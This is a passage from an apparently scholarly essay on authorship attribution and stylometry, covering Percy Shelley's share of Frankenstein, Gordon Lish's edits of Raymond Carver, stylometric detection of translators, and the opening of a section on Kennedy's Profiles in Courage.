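*Frankenstein* came out on 1 January 1818 with no author's name, and a French translation of 1821 was the first edition to credit Mary Shelley. Her account of the novel's origin, in the 1831 edition, begins in June 1816 at Lord Byron's house by Lake Geneva. Byron, his doctor John Polidori, the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley and Mary, who married Percy that December, held a contest to write a ghost story. Mary wrote that the idea for hers came in a "waking dream" and that Percy encouraged her to turn it into a novel.

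*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) traces the doubts about this account. The novel was published anonymously, as women's books often were at the time, including Jane Austen's, so readers had to guess who wrote it. In March 1818 Sir Walter Scott suggested that Percy had written the book. In 1824 an anonymous reviewer compared it with *Valperga*, the next novel Mary published, and found "not the slightest trace of the same hand". Percy always said that he had only edited *Frankenstein*, but his denials were less convincing because he had written its preface as if he were Mary and the book includes one of his poems without credit. John Lauritsen's *The Man Who Wrote Frankenstein* (2007) revived the theory that Percy wrote it, which mainstream scholars reject.

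### Whose handwriting

In 1996 Charles Robinson of the University of Delaware published a transcription of the manuscripts that distinguishes Mary's words from Percy's. The University of Delaware Messenger called the couple's handwriting "remarkably similar", and Robinson became an expert on how each of them made a "w", an "o", a "g" and an ampersand.

In *The Original Frankenstein* (2008), Robinson estimated that Percy wrote at least 4,000 to 5,000 of the novel's 72,000 words, or 5.6% to 6.9%, according to the University of Delaware. In 1978, Murray had found only about a thousand of Percy's words in the rough draft. Press reports described the new figure less precisely. History News Network's *Percy Bysshe Shelley helped wife Mary write Frankenstein, claims professor* says Percy made 5,000 "changes", but one change can be a single word or a whole sentence. Its examples are small but noticeable.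 Percy made the monster's hair "lustrous black" and had Victor Frankenstein call his creature "beautiful" instead of "handsome".

Robinson's count covers only what Percy added. Percy also deleted many of Mary's words, including, according to The Independent's *The Original Frankenstein, By Mary Shelley with Percy Shelley*, her religious references. A percentage of the finished text leaves out these deletions.

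The count also assumes that Mary composed everything in her handwriting, but she often wrote out other people's work. Several of Percy's works survive in her handwriting, including *Prometheus Unbound*, *The Cenci* and *The Mask of Anarchy*, and she also copied for Byron and the novelist Thomas Love Peacock. If she was copying when she wrote out *Frankenstein*, the pages in her hand could contain any amount of Percy's prose. The words in Percy's hand are less likely to be Mary's, because there is no evidence that he copied for anyone else, although he could have written down a phrase she had just spoken. So 4,000 to 5,000 words is close to a minimum for Percy's contribution, and we can't tell the maximum from the handwriting alone.

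Robinson had other reasons to credit Mary. Several people who knew the couple, including Byron and Mary's father, the philosopher and novelist William Godwin, said she wrote the book. Robinson also relied on the surviving draft, in which the writer sometimes abandons a sentence halfway and tries another, as a person who is copying seldom does. But according to Edward James's *Frankenstein 1816/17 and 1818*, Mary's original text survives only from a point in the first chapter, so the explorer Walton's letters, which open the novel, are missing.

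### Testing the handwriting by style

Suddaby and Ross, of the University of Edinburgh, studied the wording of *Frankenstein*. If Mary had copied out a novel that Percy composed, the manuscript would be in her handwriting but would still show his use of small words.

They compared the 1818 text with 38 others by nine writers, including six novels by Mary, two by Percy, three volumes of his poetry, and fiction by Mary's parents, Godwin and Mary Wollstonecraft. They avoided the later editions of *Frankenstein* because Godwin had made many of the changes in them. They profiled Percy's poetry separately from his prose and left out his essays, which differed so much from his novels that including them made the methods less accurate. His prose sample therefore consists of two Gothic novels that he published as a teenager, in 1810 and 1811. Style drifts over the years, so these are not ideal evidence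 of how he would have written a novel in 1817.

They first used Burrows's Delta, which measures how much a text's frequencies of common words differ from a known writer's. With 200 common words, the distance from *Frankenstein* was 0.642 for Mary, 0.840 for Godwin and 0.938 for Percy's novels. Wollstonecraft and the American novelist Charles Brockden Brown were also closer than Percy, who came fifth. Mary was still the closest when Suddaby and Ross used 100 or 500 words, counted sequences of three characters, or changed the formula for distance. When they compared individual books, the closest to *Frankenstein* was *Valperga*, the novel in which the reviewer of 1824 had seen no sign of the same author.

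The list of 200 words printed with the study is probably not the one that produced these scores, which makes the calculation hard to repeat. It contains "im", "cant", "guess" and "stuff", and looks like a list from modern informal writing. It also contains pronouns that Suddaby and Ross say they removed.

Their other attribution method was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary separating two writers' known texts by the widest margin, then checks which side the disputed text falls on. They ran it in 116 versions. They tried 29 sizes of feature list, from 50 words to 2,000 three-character sequences, each with and without removing the words or sequences that appear in too few books. They ran all of these once with every writer in the collection and once with only Mary's and Percy's novels. All 116 versions attributed *Frankenstein* to Mary.

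These 116 confirmations are not independent, because every version used the same books, and the classifier turned out to favour Mary. Suddaby and Ross checked both methods by holding out each text in turn and using the rest to identify its writer. Delta was right 96% of the time, and its only mistake was attributing one of Peacock's novels to Scott. The classifier was right 79% of the time (the paper counts four mistakes but lists six), and it wrongly attributed to Mary both of her mother's novels, both of Percy's, and a volume of his poetry.

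The classifier attributed to Mary the two novels that Percy certainly wrote, so it would probably have attributed *Frankenstein* to her even if he had written it. The likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, and the result is almost no evidence either way. Suddaby and Ross suspect that the classifier favours Mary because her style is fairly close to Percy's and Wollstonecraft's and because the collection has six of her novels and only two by each of them. They advise giving its results less weight. Delta is better evidence, since it correctly attributed Percy's novels to him.

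### The impostors method

Delta and the support vector machine are attribution methods, which choose the most likely writer from a list of candidates. For verification, which does not assume that the real writer is on the list, Suddaby and Ross used Koppel and Winter's impostors method, published in 2014.

The method needs a set of texts that the suspected writer certainly wrote and a set by other people, the impostors. In each round the program picks half of the impostors and half of the words at random. It then checks whether the disputed text is closer to one of the suspect's texts than to any of the chosen impostors. The score is the share of 100 rounds that the suspect wins. Because the words change each round, a chance resemblance in a few of them is less likely to decide the result. If *Frankenstein* resembled Mary's novels only in its use of five or six words, she would lose many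 of the rounds that left those words out.

Mary scored 1, meaning she won every round, whether the program counted words or three-character sequences. Godwin scored 0.05 on words and 0.07 on sequences, and everyone else, including Percy, scored 0.

A verification method also needs a threshold, and Grant's complaint was that no principled one exists. Here the software set thresholds by testing the method on the texts in the collection. For words, a score below 0.20 meant no, one above 0.78 meant yes, and anything in between was undecided. These thresholds suit these books and would have to be recalculated for others. But Mary's and Percy's scores are so far apart that any reasonable threshold would give the same answer.

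The impostors method favors a writer with six novels in the collection over one with two, because the first has more chances to be the closest match. Suddaby and Ross tested the method on the eleven undisputed texts by Mary and Percy, removing each from the comparison set in turn. The true writer scored 1 every time. Mary also scored above 0 on Percy's works, but Percy scored 0 on all of her novels. This suggests that the method is less likely to rule out Mary than to rule out Percy, which slightly weakens the result for *Frankenstein*.

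The comparison depends on Percy not having written Mary's other novels. He died in July 1822, and four of the six came out between 1826 and 1837.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

The handwriting alone cannot rule out that Mary was copying out a novel of Percy's, but the style evidence makes this very unlikely, which supports Robinson's assumption that the words in her hand are mostly hers. The two kinds of evidence are largely independent, since no one who forged or misread a manuscript could have adjusted the frequencies of small words across a whole novel.

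Suddaby and Ross go further and call it very improbable that Percy played a heavy role in composing the text. Their tests do not show this, because each one scores the whole novel and finds the nearest writer. Suppose Mary used some word 3 times per thousand words and Percy used it once. The word would occur about 2.86 times per thousand if Percy wrote 7% of the novel's words, and 2.5 times if he wrote a quarter of them. Both rates are closer to Mary's than to Percy's, so she would be the nearest writer either way.

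The manuscript is still the only good measure of how much Percy wrote. To measure his share by style, someone would have to mix passages known to be his and Mary's in known proportions and see at what point the scores change. The one book in the collection that they wrote together, *History of a Six Weeks' Tour*, is not a useful benchmark. In the comparison with 200 words, it ranked tenth of the eleven profiles in closeness to *Frankenstein*, probably because it is a travel book. A sliding window would not help much either, since the changes people quote from Percy are words and phrases scattered through Mary's sentences.

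Scholars who accept the figure disagree about what to call him. Robinson (1996), in *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks*, calls Percy "an able midwife", but the 2008 edition credits the novel to Mary "with" Percy. Another editor, James Rieger, called him a "minor collaborator". Edward James objects that Percy did no more than a modern publisher's editor might, and that publishers do not put editors' names on title pages. Since they agree about the manuscript, more evidence from it would not settle the argument. The career of the American short-story writer Raymond Carver shows how much a publisher's editor might do.

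### What was in Lish's boxes

Carver (1938–1988) wrote about waitresses, salesmen and drinkers whose lives were going wrong. His best-known collection, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981), has seventeen stories in prose so bare that critics took it as the model for a style they called minimalism. His editor was Gordon Lish, a friend since 1967, who published his stories in the magazine Esquire and later at the publisher Knopf.

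For years Lish told friends that he had changed some of Carver's stories so much that they were more his than Carver's. Few people believed him until the journalist D. T. Max went to see the manuscripts, which he describes in *The Carver Chronicles* (Max, 1998). Ohio State University had clean drafts, with Carver's own small corrections leading from one version to the next. Indiana University's Lilly Library, which had acquired Lish's papers about seven years earlier, had pages that Lish had covered in black felt-tip, crossing out whole paragraphs and writing in others. Someone who had seen only the Ohio papers would have had good evidence that Carver worked alone.

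Max found that Carver sometimes reversed Lish's changes, but that his next draft usually included the words Lish had added. As with the pages in Mary Shelley's hand, a clean typescript doesn't show which words came from someone else.

The scholar Brian Evenson had studied the papers before Max and written an essay on them, but Carver's widow and literary executor, the poet Tess Gallagher, sent its publisher a copyright warning and the essay did not appear. Enrico Monti later went through the manuscripts of the 1981 book for an essay in The Raymond Carver Review (2007). That book is the best-documented case, because Lish kept the typescripts, his edits and Carver's letters about them.

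### The edit of 1980

Carver had long welcomed Lish's help. In a July 1970 letter, reprinted in Biblioklept's *What's the Matter, Don't You Love Me Anymore?* (2011), he thanked Lish for "the superb assist on the stories". According to Zouch Magazine's *Editorial License*, Carver delivered the manuscript of the new collection in May 1980 and told Lish not to worry about taking a pencil to the stories if he could make them better. Five weeks later Lish mailed back an edited version, which Carver did not read. North Coast Journal (2007), drawing on an essay in The New Yorker, reports that this first edit cut 40% of the manuscript. Lish then edited the retyped pages again.

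On 8 July 1980, after staying up all night with the result, Carver wrote Lish a five-page letter asking him to stop publication. He admitted that Lish's versions were better than some of the stories he had sent, and said that he owed Lish his reputation. But several writers, including Richard Ford and Donald Hall, had read the originals, and Carver did not know how he could explain the changes to them. He had also recently stopped drinking and connected the stories with his recovery. He was afraid that if the book came out in this form he might never write another story.

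Lish told Max that he remembered a letter and "just went ahead". But Giles Harvey points out in The New York Review of Books that less than a week after that letter, Carver wrote to Lish that he was "thrilled about the book", which complicates the picture of an author overruled by his editor. Carver's defenders think that his confidence had collapsed. Carver didn't specify in either letter who wrote what, but together the letters show that he knew the extent of the editing before the book came out and let it appear under his name.

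Estimates of the total cut range from about half, in Max's article, to 55%, in The Millions' *It's All Right to Cry* (2010). The cuts varied greatly from story to story, and the two people who worked through the manuscripts give different figures for some stories, with Monti mostly counting pages.

| Title in 1981 | Carver's title | Cut according to Max | Cut according to Monti |
|---|---|---|---|
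| Mr. Coffee and Mr. Fixit | Where Is Everyone? | 70% of the words | More than half of 15 pages |
| The Bath | A Small, Good Thing | One third | About two thirds |
| Tell the Women We're Going | Friendship | 40% | 18 of 37 pages (49%) |
| I Could See the Smallest Things | Want to See Something? | No figure | Almost half |
| What We Talk About When We Talk About Love | Beginners | No figure | 12 of 33 pages (36%) |

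Max writes that Lish cut "The Bath" by a third, and Monti writes that he cut it to a third. One of these is probably a slip, and Monti's figure is more plausible. Harvey counts three stories that lost at least 70%, and the Los Angeles Times' *What we talk about when we talk about Carver* (2009) reports cuts of as much as 78%. By contrast, the story called "Popular Mechanics" in the 1981 book is much the same in all its published versions. Monti counts at least nine endings that Lish rewrote or reshaped, and Harvey counts fourteen.

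Lish's cuts substantially changed some stories. In "One More Thing", a drunk named L.D. is leaving home because his wife has thrown him out. In Carver's version, he tells his wife and daughter that he loves them, his wife asks whether he calls this love, and the scene continues for several paragraphs. In Lish's version, L.D. says he wants to say one more thing but cannot think what it is. After Lish's cuts, "The Bath", about a couple waiting for their child to come out of a coma, no longer reveals whether the child lives.

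Lish also wrote new text. "Tell the Women We're Going" is about two married men who follow two teenage girls on bicycles. In Carver's version, the afternoon builds slowly to a rape and murder, which one of the men arrives in time to see. Lish cut the pursuit and wrote a short new ending in which the other man kills both girls with the same rock. Max also discovered that a description he had particularly loved, of a waitress's legs in the earlier story "They're Not Your Husband", was written by Lish.

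### Why cuts are hard for stylometry

Stylometry can sometimes detect what an editor adds, because the added words can be counted. Monti prints two versions of a short exchange between one of the men and the girls, one from a 1971 magazine and one from the 1981 book. The word "said" never appears in the earlier version, which has about 50 words, but appears seven times in the edited one, which has about 64. Lish added such tags throughout the book, and critics later treated them as a trademark of Carver's. Lish also liked to replace specific nouns with "thing" and to begin clauses with "there is" or "there was". In one passage of the story "Gazebo" he raised the number of these openings from one to five. An analyst who had Lish's edits of several other writers could look for habits like these.

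Deleted words can't be counted, but deletion can change the frequencies of the words that remain. Suppose a draft has 500 words of dialogue, in which "said" occurs 40 times, and 500 words of a character's reflections, in which "because" occurs 10 times. Neither word occurs in the other half, so the rates per thousand words are 40 for "said" and 10 for "because". If an editor deletes the reflections, the rates become 80 and 0. Delta would show a large change of style, although the original writer chose every remaining word, and the result would be the same if the writer had made the cut. If the editor had instead removed every other sentence regardless of content, the rates would hardly have changed, and half the text could have been deleted without the word frequencies showing it.

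Lish cut selectively. Monti found that Lish removed descriptions, side stories, signs of hope and passages in which characters examine their feelings. He also broke up paragraphs. In "I Could See the Smallest Things" he split one paragraph into six and changed almost none of the words. The page looks much sparser to readers, but counts of common words would barely change.

These edits also affect what counts as a sample of Carver's writing. The novelist Geoffrey Wolff, reviewing Carver's first major collection in 1976, wrote that the prose "carries his mark everywhere" and that he would like to think he could identify Carver from a paragraph. Lish had edited that collection too. If an analyst used the first two collections as samples of Carver's writing and compared them with the next one, *Cathedral* (1983), which Lish barely edited, the analyst might decide that someone else had written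 *Cathedral*. Many critics noticed the change in style and attributed it to Carver's life, arguing that he had stopped drinking, found happiness with Gallagher and begun to write fuller, more hopeful stories. But Monti points out that Carver wrote most of the 1981 stories after he had begun to recover, and that the fuller versions already had the hopeful tone.

William Stull and Maureen Carroll, with Gallagher's support, published the uncut text in 2009 as *Beginners*, Carver's title for the collection. No stylometric study seems to have compared it with the 1981 book. The pair would make a good test because there is a record of who made the changes. Lish also published his own fiction, so a researcher could check whether his edits moved the stories towards his style or only away from Carver's.

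Related studies have concentrated on what second writers add. Gladwin, Lavin and Look extended rolling analysis, the sliding-window method, to judge what H. P. Lovecraft had contributed to "The Loved Dead", a 1924 horror story by Clifford Martin Eddy. Eddy's family and a leading Lovecraft scholar disagree about who wrote it. In a 2016 conference paper, Choiński and Rybicki looked for traces of Thomas Foxcroft in the work of the colonial American preacher Jonathan Edwards. ADHO (2016) lists the paper under the keyword "editorial attribution".

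### Whether an editor can be an author

Lish saw himself as Carver's ventriloquist. After Carver broke with him, Lish asked friends whether he should make his "surrogate work" public. The novelist Don DeLillo accepted Lish's account but advised against going public, because he thought readers would resent Lish for complicating their enjoyment. He also told Lish to take good care of his archives.

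Evenson comes closest to supporting Lish. He considers Lish "almost as responsible as Carver" for the stories he worked on, and compares the result to a musical with words and music by different people. The characters, settings and plots are Carver's, but the minimalist tone is Lish's. Gary Fisketjon, who edited Carver at Knopf after Lish, takes the opposite view. He says he edits some writers a lot and others a little, but "either way, it's their story". Ford told Max he had "absolute confidence" that Carver wrote everything in his stories.

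The Lilly manuscripts refute Ford's statement if he meant that Carver composed every sentence, but not Fisketjon's, which is about whose work the story is once the writer has accepted the changes. In Love's terms, Fisketjon is talking about declarative authorship and Evenson about who did the revising and some of the executive work, so both can be right. A drawback of Fisketjon's rule is that it makes the person who signs answerable for every word an editor supplies, including, in recent disputes, words that an author says a hired editor produced with AI.

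Consent is therefore important to the argument over *Beginners*. Stull and Carroll present the book as a restoration of what Carver wanted. They cite the letter of July 1980 and Carver's last selection of stories, *Where I'm Calling From* (1988), in which he used three of his original versions in place of Lish's. Gallagher likewise takes the letter as proof that Carver never ultimately accepted the edits. Harvey replies that the same selection contains eight stories from the 1981 book in the form Lish gave them. By 1988 Carver was famous and no longer worked with Lish, so he could have restored those too. Their inclusion is good evidence that he was willing to publish Lish's versions under his name, though not that he had written their endings. Harvey also thinks the uncut book is worse, but if he is right, that is evidence of Lish's skill as an editor and has no bearing on what Carver agreed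 to.

When he and Lish were preparing *Cathedral*, Carver asked for Lish's help as "a good editor, the best", and "not as my ghost". He also called "The Bath" and "A Small, Good Thing" two different stories. For a few of the most heavily edited stories, it seems fairest to treat the two versions this way, and Lish has a reasonable claim to be coauthor of the 1981 version. For most of the others, Lish was an unusually forceful editor. Even in "Tell the Women We're Going", which has an ending by Lish, the men, the girls and the murder came from Carver. So Lish's claim that some stories were more his than Carver's goes too far, unless one counts only the tone.

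Whether Percy Shelley or Lish seems to have had more influence depends on what one measures. Nobody has counted the words that Lish added, but if they were a modest share of the text, that share would make his influence look small compared with his cutting half of Carver's book. Percy's share of *Frankenstein* is easier to express as a percentage because he mostly added and replaced words, and left the novel's length and plot largely unchanged.

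Gallagher, who opposed Evenson's essay, has said that she gave Carver the idea for his later story "Cathedral", in which a blind man visits a married couple, and that she wrote or helped to shape several of its key lines. She has also said that she suggested the champagne cork that ends "Errand", his story about the death of Chekhov. Max could not check these claims against drafts, because Gallagher held most of the late manuscripts. Even drafts might not settle the question. Carver boasted to Lish that "Cathedral" had gone "straight from the typewriter into the mail", and a clean typescript would look the same whether or not someone had suggested a line.

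## Translators: a Virginia Woolf novel in Polish

Gordon Lish replaced some of Carver's sentences, but a translator replaces every sentence in a book, and so does what Love calls the executive work. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) includes two English versions of the same Italian passage about sea water. The sea "plays funny tricks" in one and "makes extraordinary changes" in the other.

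Stylometry counts words that people choose without thinking. In a translated book the translator chose those words, yet stylometry usually identifies the original author. But in a Polish translation of Virginia Woolf's *Night and Day*, it also located, to within a chapter, the place where one translator took over from another.

### Where the second translator began

Anna Kołyszko, one of Poland's most eminent translators, died of cancer while working on the novel. (A library record, *Dane szczegółowe autora*, gives her dates as 1953 to 2009.) She had finished 25 chapters and left scattered notes on the 26th. Magda Heydel, a Woolf specialist, turned the notes into a chapter, translated the rest and edited the whole text. In a television interview in 2011, Heydel left it to readers to decide whether the change of translator was noticeable.

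Heydel then tested this with Jan Rybicki, a stylometrist in Kraków who also translates fiction. Their 2012 conference paper, *The Stylometry of Collaborative Translation*, describes how they cut the Polish text into fragments of equal size and compared the fragments with one another. Unlike the rolling analysis of *Henry VIII*, this method needed no samples of either translator's other work.

For each fragment, a program counted the most frequent words and converted the counts to z-scores, as in Burrows's Delta. It then grouped the most similar fragments and merged the groups until they formed a single tree. The tree can change with the length of the word list, so the program drew many trees, using up to 1,000 words and different rules for discarding words that some fragments lacked. It combined them into a consensus tree, which keeps only the groupings that recur in a set share of the trees,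 often half. This gives the analyst less chance to pick, by accident or on purpose, the one setting that produces a clear answer.

The analysis placed the change of translator at the beginning of chapter 27 for every fragment size. Heydel supplied the true history only after the first analysis had given this result. Kołyszko's finished work had ended one chapter earlier. Heydel and Rybicki think Heydel preserved Kołyszko's style so well in chapter 26 that her own became visible only in the next chapter. That is plausible, since she built chapter 26 from Kołyszko's notes, but imprecision would also explain the one-chapter difference, because some fragments were about as long as a chapter.

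Heydel edited Kołyszko's chapters, mainly changing the syntax. Rearranging a long sentence often changes its conjunctions, which are among the words the program counts, so her editing should have blurred the border between the two translators. The program still found it, which makes the result more impressive.

The researchers already knew that one translator had taken over from another, which also made the test easier, since the program only had to find where the change came. A novel can change partway through for reasons unrelated to its translators, such as more dialogue in the later chapters. Running the same test on matching fragments of Woolf's English text would show whether the original also divides near chapter 27, but the conference paper reports no such check.

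### The same chapters among other books

Heydel and Rybicki next compared the two parts of the novel with nine other translations. Five were by Heydel, of three works by Woolf and one each by Graham Swift and Joseph Conrad. Four were by Kołyszko, of works by Cormac McCarthy, Henry Miller, Philip Roth and Salman Rushdie. The tree separated Heydel's other translations from Kołyszko's, but it grouped both parts of *Night and Day* with Heydel's, including the chapters that Kołyszko had translated. An analyst using only these samples to identify the translator of chapter 10 would have named the wrong person.

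Heydel's editing could be the reason, but so could Woolf's own writing, since Heydel's samples included three Woolf translations and Kołyszko's included none. The two translators had never translated different books by the same author, so their work alone cannot show which explanation is right.

When Heydel and Rybicki added translations by other people, the books grouped mostly by original author. Five Woolf translations by four translators grouped together, with *Orlando* a little apart. Heydel's and Kołyszko's other translations were now grouped with other people's translations of the same novelists.

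### Why the author shows through

Rybicki had already seen this in a 2009 conference paper, *Translation and Delta Revisited*, which used ten Polish translations of Jane Austen's novels by four translators and five translations of other writers by the same four. Delta correctly attributed the Austen novels to Austen in all nine cases, but it identified the translator correctly in at most five of eleven.

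To keep the translator constant, he also tested 21 of his own translations. His translations of five John le Carré novels resembled one another closely. But in two runs, Delta ranked Chuck Barris above le Carré as the most likely author of a le Carré novel. Barris's *Confessions of a Dangerous Mind* can be read as a parody of a spy thriller, so some of what looks like an author's style in translation may come from the genre.

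Rybicki (2013), in *Stylometryczna niewidzialność tłumacza* ("The translator's stylometric invisibility"), compared 23 English novels with their French and Polish translations, and 48 French novels with their English and Polish translations. He counted only words that occurred in every text of a set, which removed names and most words tied to a subject. The translations still grouped mostly by original author. For example, Romey and Rolet translated both Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* and Anne Brontë's *Agnes Grey* into French, but their *Shirley* came out closest to Charlotte's *Jane Eyre*, which somebody else had translated.

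This is puzzling because common words in one language have no fixed counterparts in another. Polish has no words for "the" and "a", and English has none for the very common Polish word "się". Rybicki has no theory of why the method works, and compares himself to a laboratory worker who uses litmus paper without knowing why it changes colour. The method probably works partly because translators leave a book's structure alone. If a novel is mostly dialogue, so is every translation of it, and dialogue uses small words at different rates from description.

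One exception is Tadeusz Boy-Żeleński, perhaps the most distinguished Polish translator of French literature, who translated both Balzac and Proust. His Balzac translations grouped with his Proust rather than with other translators' Balzac. When Rybicki added Boy-Żeleński's own essays and memoirs, they grouped with his translations too.

John Burrows, the inventor of Delta, had found a similar difference between translators in 2002, when he compared English versions of the Roman satirist Juvenal with the translators' own verse. Samuel Johnson translated Juvenal much as he wrote his own poems, but John Dryden was, in Burrows's words, "able to conceal" his hand. Rybicki suggests that translators are easier to detect in poetry because poets usually translate it. In *The great mystery of the (almost) invisible translator* (2012), he describes the exceptions as "highly adaptative" translations.

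### How both results can hold

A simple model explains how the same method can find the author in one test and the translator in another. Suppose that the rate at which a translated text uses some common word is

$$x = m + a + t + e$$

where $m$ is the usual rate in that language, $a$ is the effect of the original author, $t$ is the effect of the translator and $e$ is everything else, such as genre or date. The gap between two texts in the same language is then

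$$x_1 - x_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (t_1 - t_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

If the two texts have the same author, the first bracket is zero and the translators account for much of what remains. If they have the same translator, the second bracket is zero.

Suppose, with invented figures per thousand words, that Woolf raises the rate of a word by 5 and Roth lowers it by 5, while Kołyszko raises it by 2 and Heydel lowers it by 2. Kołyszko's Woolf is then 7 above the usual rate, Heydel's Woolf is 3 above it and Kołyszko's Roth is 3 below it. Kołyszko's Woolf is 4 away from Heydel's Woolf but 10 away from her own Roth, so a program that groups similar texts will put the two Woolf translations together. Within *Night and Day*, all the text is Woolf's, so the gap of 4 marks the change of translator. In this example, Boy-Żeleński's own effect would be larger than the difference between Balzac and Proust.

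In 2019, Hoover's *The Invisible Translator Revisited* tested the idea on English translations of Russian fiction by Chekhov, Dostoevsky, Gogol, Tolstoy, Turgenev and others. Hoover used a support vector machine and a nearest shrunken centroid classifier, which compares a text with each writer's average profile after reducing small differences that may be noise. For the last of the three tests, he trained both classifiers on Constance Garnett's translations of Tolstoy and on Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky's translations of Dostoevsky. He then tested them on the same translators' versions of other authors.

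| What the classifier had to name | Texts tested | Right by guessing | Shrunken centroid | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author, on books absent from the training set | 47 | 20% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| The author, when different people had translated that author's training texts | 44 | 20% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| The translator, when the authors were new | 33 | 50% | 81.2% | 93.9% |

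The percentages come from running each text 20 times with word lists of different lengths, so Hoover's totals of 660 to 940 overstate the number of independent trials. In the test in the last row, every Pevear and Volokhonsky text was by Gogol. If Gogol's prose is closer to Dostoevsky's than to Tolstoy's, the classifier could have succeeded without detecting a translator.

Hoover's final comparison deals with this by using Gogol translations by Garnett and by Pevear and Volokhonsky, many of them of the same work. He removed more than 4,000 names, spelling variants and similar giveaways, then looked for words that one side used consistently and the other avoided. The Gogol texts grouped by translator. Garnett favoured "till", "fancy", "drawing-room" and "upon", and Pevear and Volokhonsky favoured "until", "everyone" and contractions such as "I'll". Some of these habits reflect the period as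 much as the person, since Garnett was working in the early twentieth century and Pevear and Volokhonsky began publishing their translations near its end.

### Two English versions of *Ghosts*

Translators who worked closer together in time can be harder to separate. In *Chasing the Ghosts of Ibsen*, Lynch and Vogel (2009) studied three plays by Henrik Ibsen, *A Doll's House*, *Ghosts* and *The Master Builder*, in the original Norwegian and in German and English translations. They took samples of equal size from the lines of eleven characters, cut each sample into five pieces and compared how often letters and other units appeared in each piece. By this measure, a character has a distinct voice if the pieces of that character's lines are more like one another than like any other character's.

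Translation weakened some of these voices. Engstrand, the carpenter in *Ghosts*, was consistent in Norwegian and English but not in German, while Nora in *A Doll's House* was distinct in all three languages. Translation preserved the differences between plays better than those between characters, since pieces from the same play resembled each other in every language. William Archer worked on all the English versions used for this test, so his style can't explain the differences between the plays in English.

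Lynch and Vogel then compared Archer's *Ghosts* with another English translation by Robert Farquharson Sharp. When a character's pieces did not match one another, they were usually closest to the same character in the other man's version rather than to other characters by the same translator. Lynch and Vogel conclude that neither man imposed much of his own style. By contrast, Rybicki had found in 2006 that two English translations of the Polish novelist Henryk Sienkiewicz separated cleanly. Those translations were made almost a century apart, and the second translator had deliberately modernized the language.

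Sharp's characters resembled Archer's more often than the reverse, which led Lynch and Vogel to suggest that Sharp had consulted the earlier translation. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because Archer's characters were also more uniform, so a passage of Sharp's could easily resemble one of them by chance. Translators working independently will also often choose the same words for the same line.

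### Telling translators apart now

Newer classifiers do better when every translator has worked on the same original. Scalena and colleagues used novels in seven languages, each with English translations by two professionals, and added machine translations of the same paragraphs. Their classifiers had to decide whether a paragraph came from the first translator, the second or the machine. They were right 86% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for Japanese to 99% for Chinese.

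Some of that success comes from recognizing the machine translation. But if the three kinds of paragraph were equally common, a classifier that always recognized the machine and guessed between the two humans would score only 67%. An average of 86% would mean that it assigned at least 79% of the human paragraphs to the right translator. People find it hard even to tell human from machine translation. Two annotators who tried this with 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* were right about 60% of the time.

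Translators' individual habits can survive close teamwork too. Twelve translators worked on the Chinese version of a Japanese novel, *The New Tale of Genji*, under a common translation policy. Li et al. could still tell them apart by their function words and punctuation, though less clearly in passages where several assistants had worked.

### What a match between translations can prove

These successes depend on comparisons that may not be possible in a real dispute. Suppose police have an anonymous manifesto in English, translated from Polish, and English translations of a suspect's essays. If the texts match, the suspect may have written the manifesto, but the match could also come from a shared translator or from habits common to English translations from Polish. The Polish originals of both the manifesto and the essays, if they survive, would be better evidence because no translator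 has affected their wording.

If only translations exist, the analyst needs to know how much each translator's style affects the counts. Ideally, the samples would include one author's work translated by several people, and several authors' work translated by each of those people. Heydel and Rybicki had Heydel's and Kołyszko's translations of several authors each, but the two translators had no author in common outside *Night and Day*, so the comparison could not show whether Woolf's writing or Heydel's editing had moved Kołyszko's chapters across the tree. They could be confident about who had translated those chapters because Kołyszko had left them finished and Heydel was alive to describe how she had edited them.

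A text may also match a translator's style because a language model imitated it. Scalena and colleagues gave three small language models 20 examples of one translator's work and asked for new translations in the same style. The classifiers assigned 24% to 32% of the output to that translator, up from 8% to 10%. The models dated from 2024, and stronger ones can probably imitate a translator more closely.

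## Political ghostwriters: John F. Kennedy's Profiles in Courage

Publishers usually name a book's translator but often leave out its ghostwriter. The ghostwriter knows most about how the text was written, but may have promised not to discuss it. Politicians use ghostwriters so routinely that readers seldom ask who wrote a senator's book, but in 1957 they asked whether John F. Kennedy had written *Profiles in Courage*, because it had won a Pulitzer Prize and he hoped to become president.

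*Profiles in Courage* is a set of short studies of eight US senators who took unpopular stands. John F. Kennedy worked on it with his aide Theodore Sorensen in 1954 and 1955, while recovering from back surgery, and Harper & Brothers published it in January 1956. In May 1957 it won the Pulitzer Prize for biography. According to The Pop History Dig, the prize board rejected its jury's nominations to choose it, and the New York Times columnist Arthur Krock, a friend of Kennedy's father, boasted of having lobbied for the book.

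By then people in New York had been saying for some time that Sorensen wrote it. In an oral history, Columbia University Libraries' *John B. Oakes* (2006), John Oakes, an editor at the Times, recalled asking an editor at Harper about the rumours over dinner and getting an angry denial. A few days later, he said, he went to Washington to talk politics with Kennedy, who handed him a letter insisting that he was the author. Kennedy then rang for an assistant, who Oakes thought might well have been Sorensen, and the assistant brought in notebooks in Kennedy's own handwriting. Kennedy would discuss nothing else for at least half an hour, and Oakes left "quite convinced".

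### The charge on television

On 7 December 1957 (It's About TV, *This week in TV Guide*, 2016), the columnist Drew Pearson said on Mike Wallace's ABC interview programme that Kennedy had won a Pulitzer for a book somebody else had written for him, and named Sorensen. Kennedy's father wanted to sue for $50 million. The family's lawyer, Clark Clifford, went to the network with Robert Kennedy and threatened a suit unless it withdrew the claim.

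Kennedy's side offered his handwritten notes and an affidavit from Sorensen, who swore that he had only helped assemble and prepare research and other materials for the book. ABC retracted the charge and apologized, which made Wallace furious. More than thirty years later, a reader repeated the defence in a letter to American Heritage, headed *Fallen Idol?*, saying that Kennedy had silenced his critics by producing his notes and "his handwritten manuscript".

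There seems to have been no such manuscript. The notes, now in the Kennedy Library, are mostly preliminary jottings about John Quincy Adams, one of the eight senators. The historian Garry Wills found no draft of any substantial part of the book in them. Like the pages in Mary Shelley's hand, the notes show who wrote them down, but here the handwritten words are not the text of the book.

### Why the evidence of 1957 settled so little

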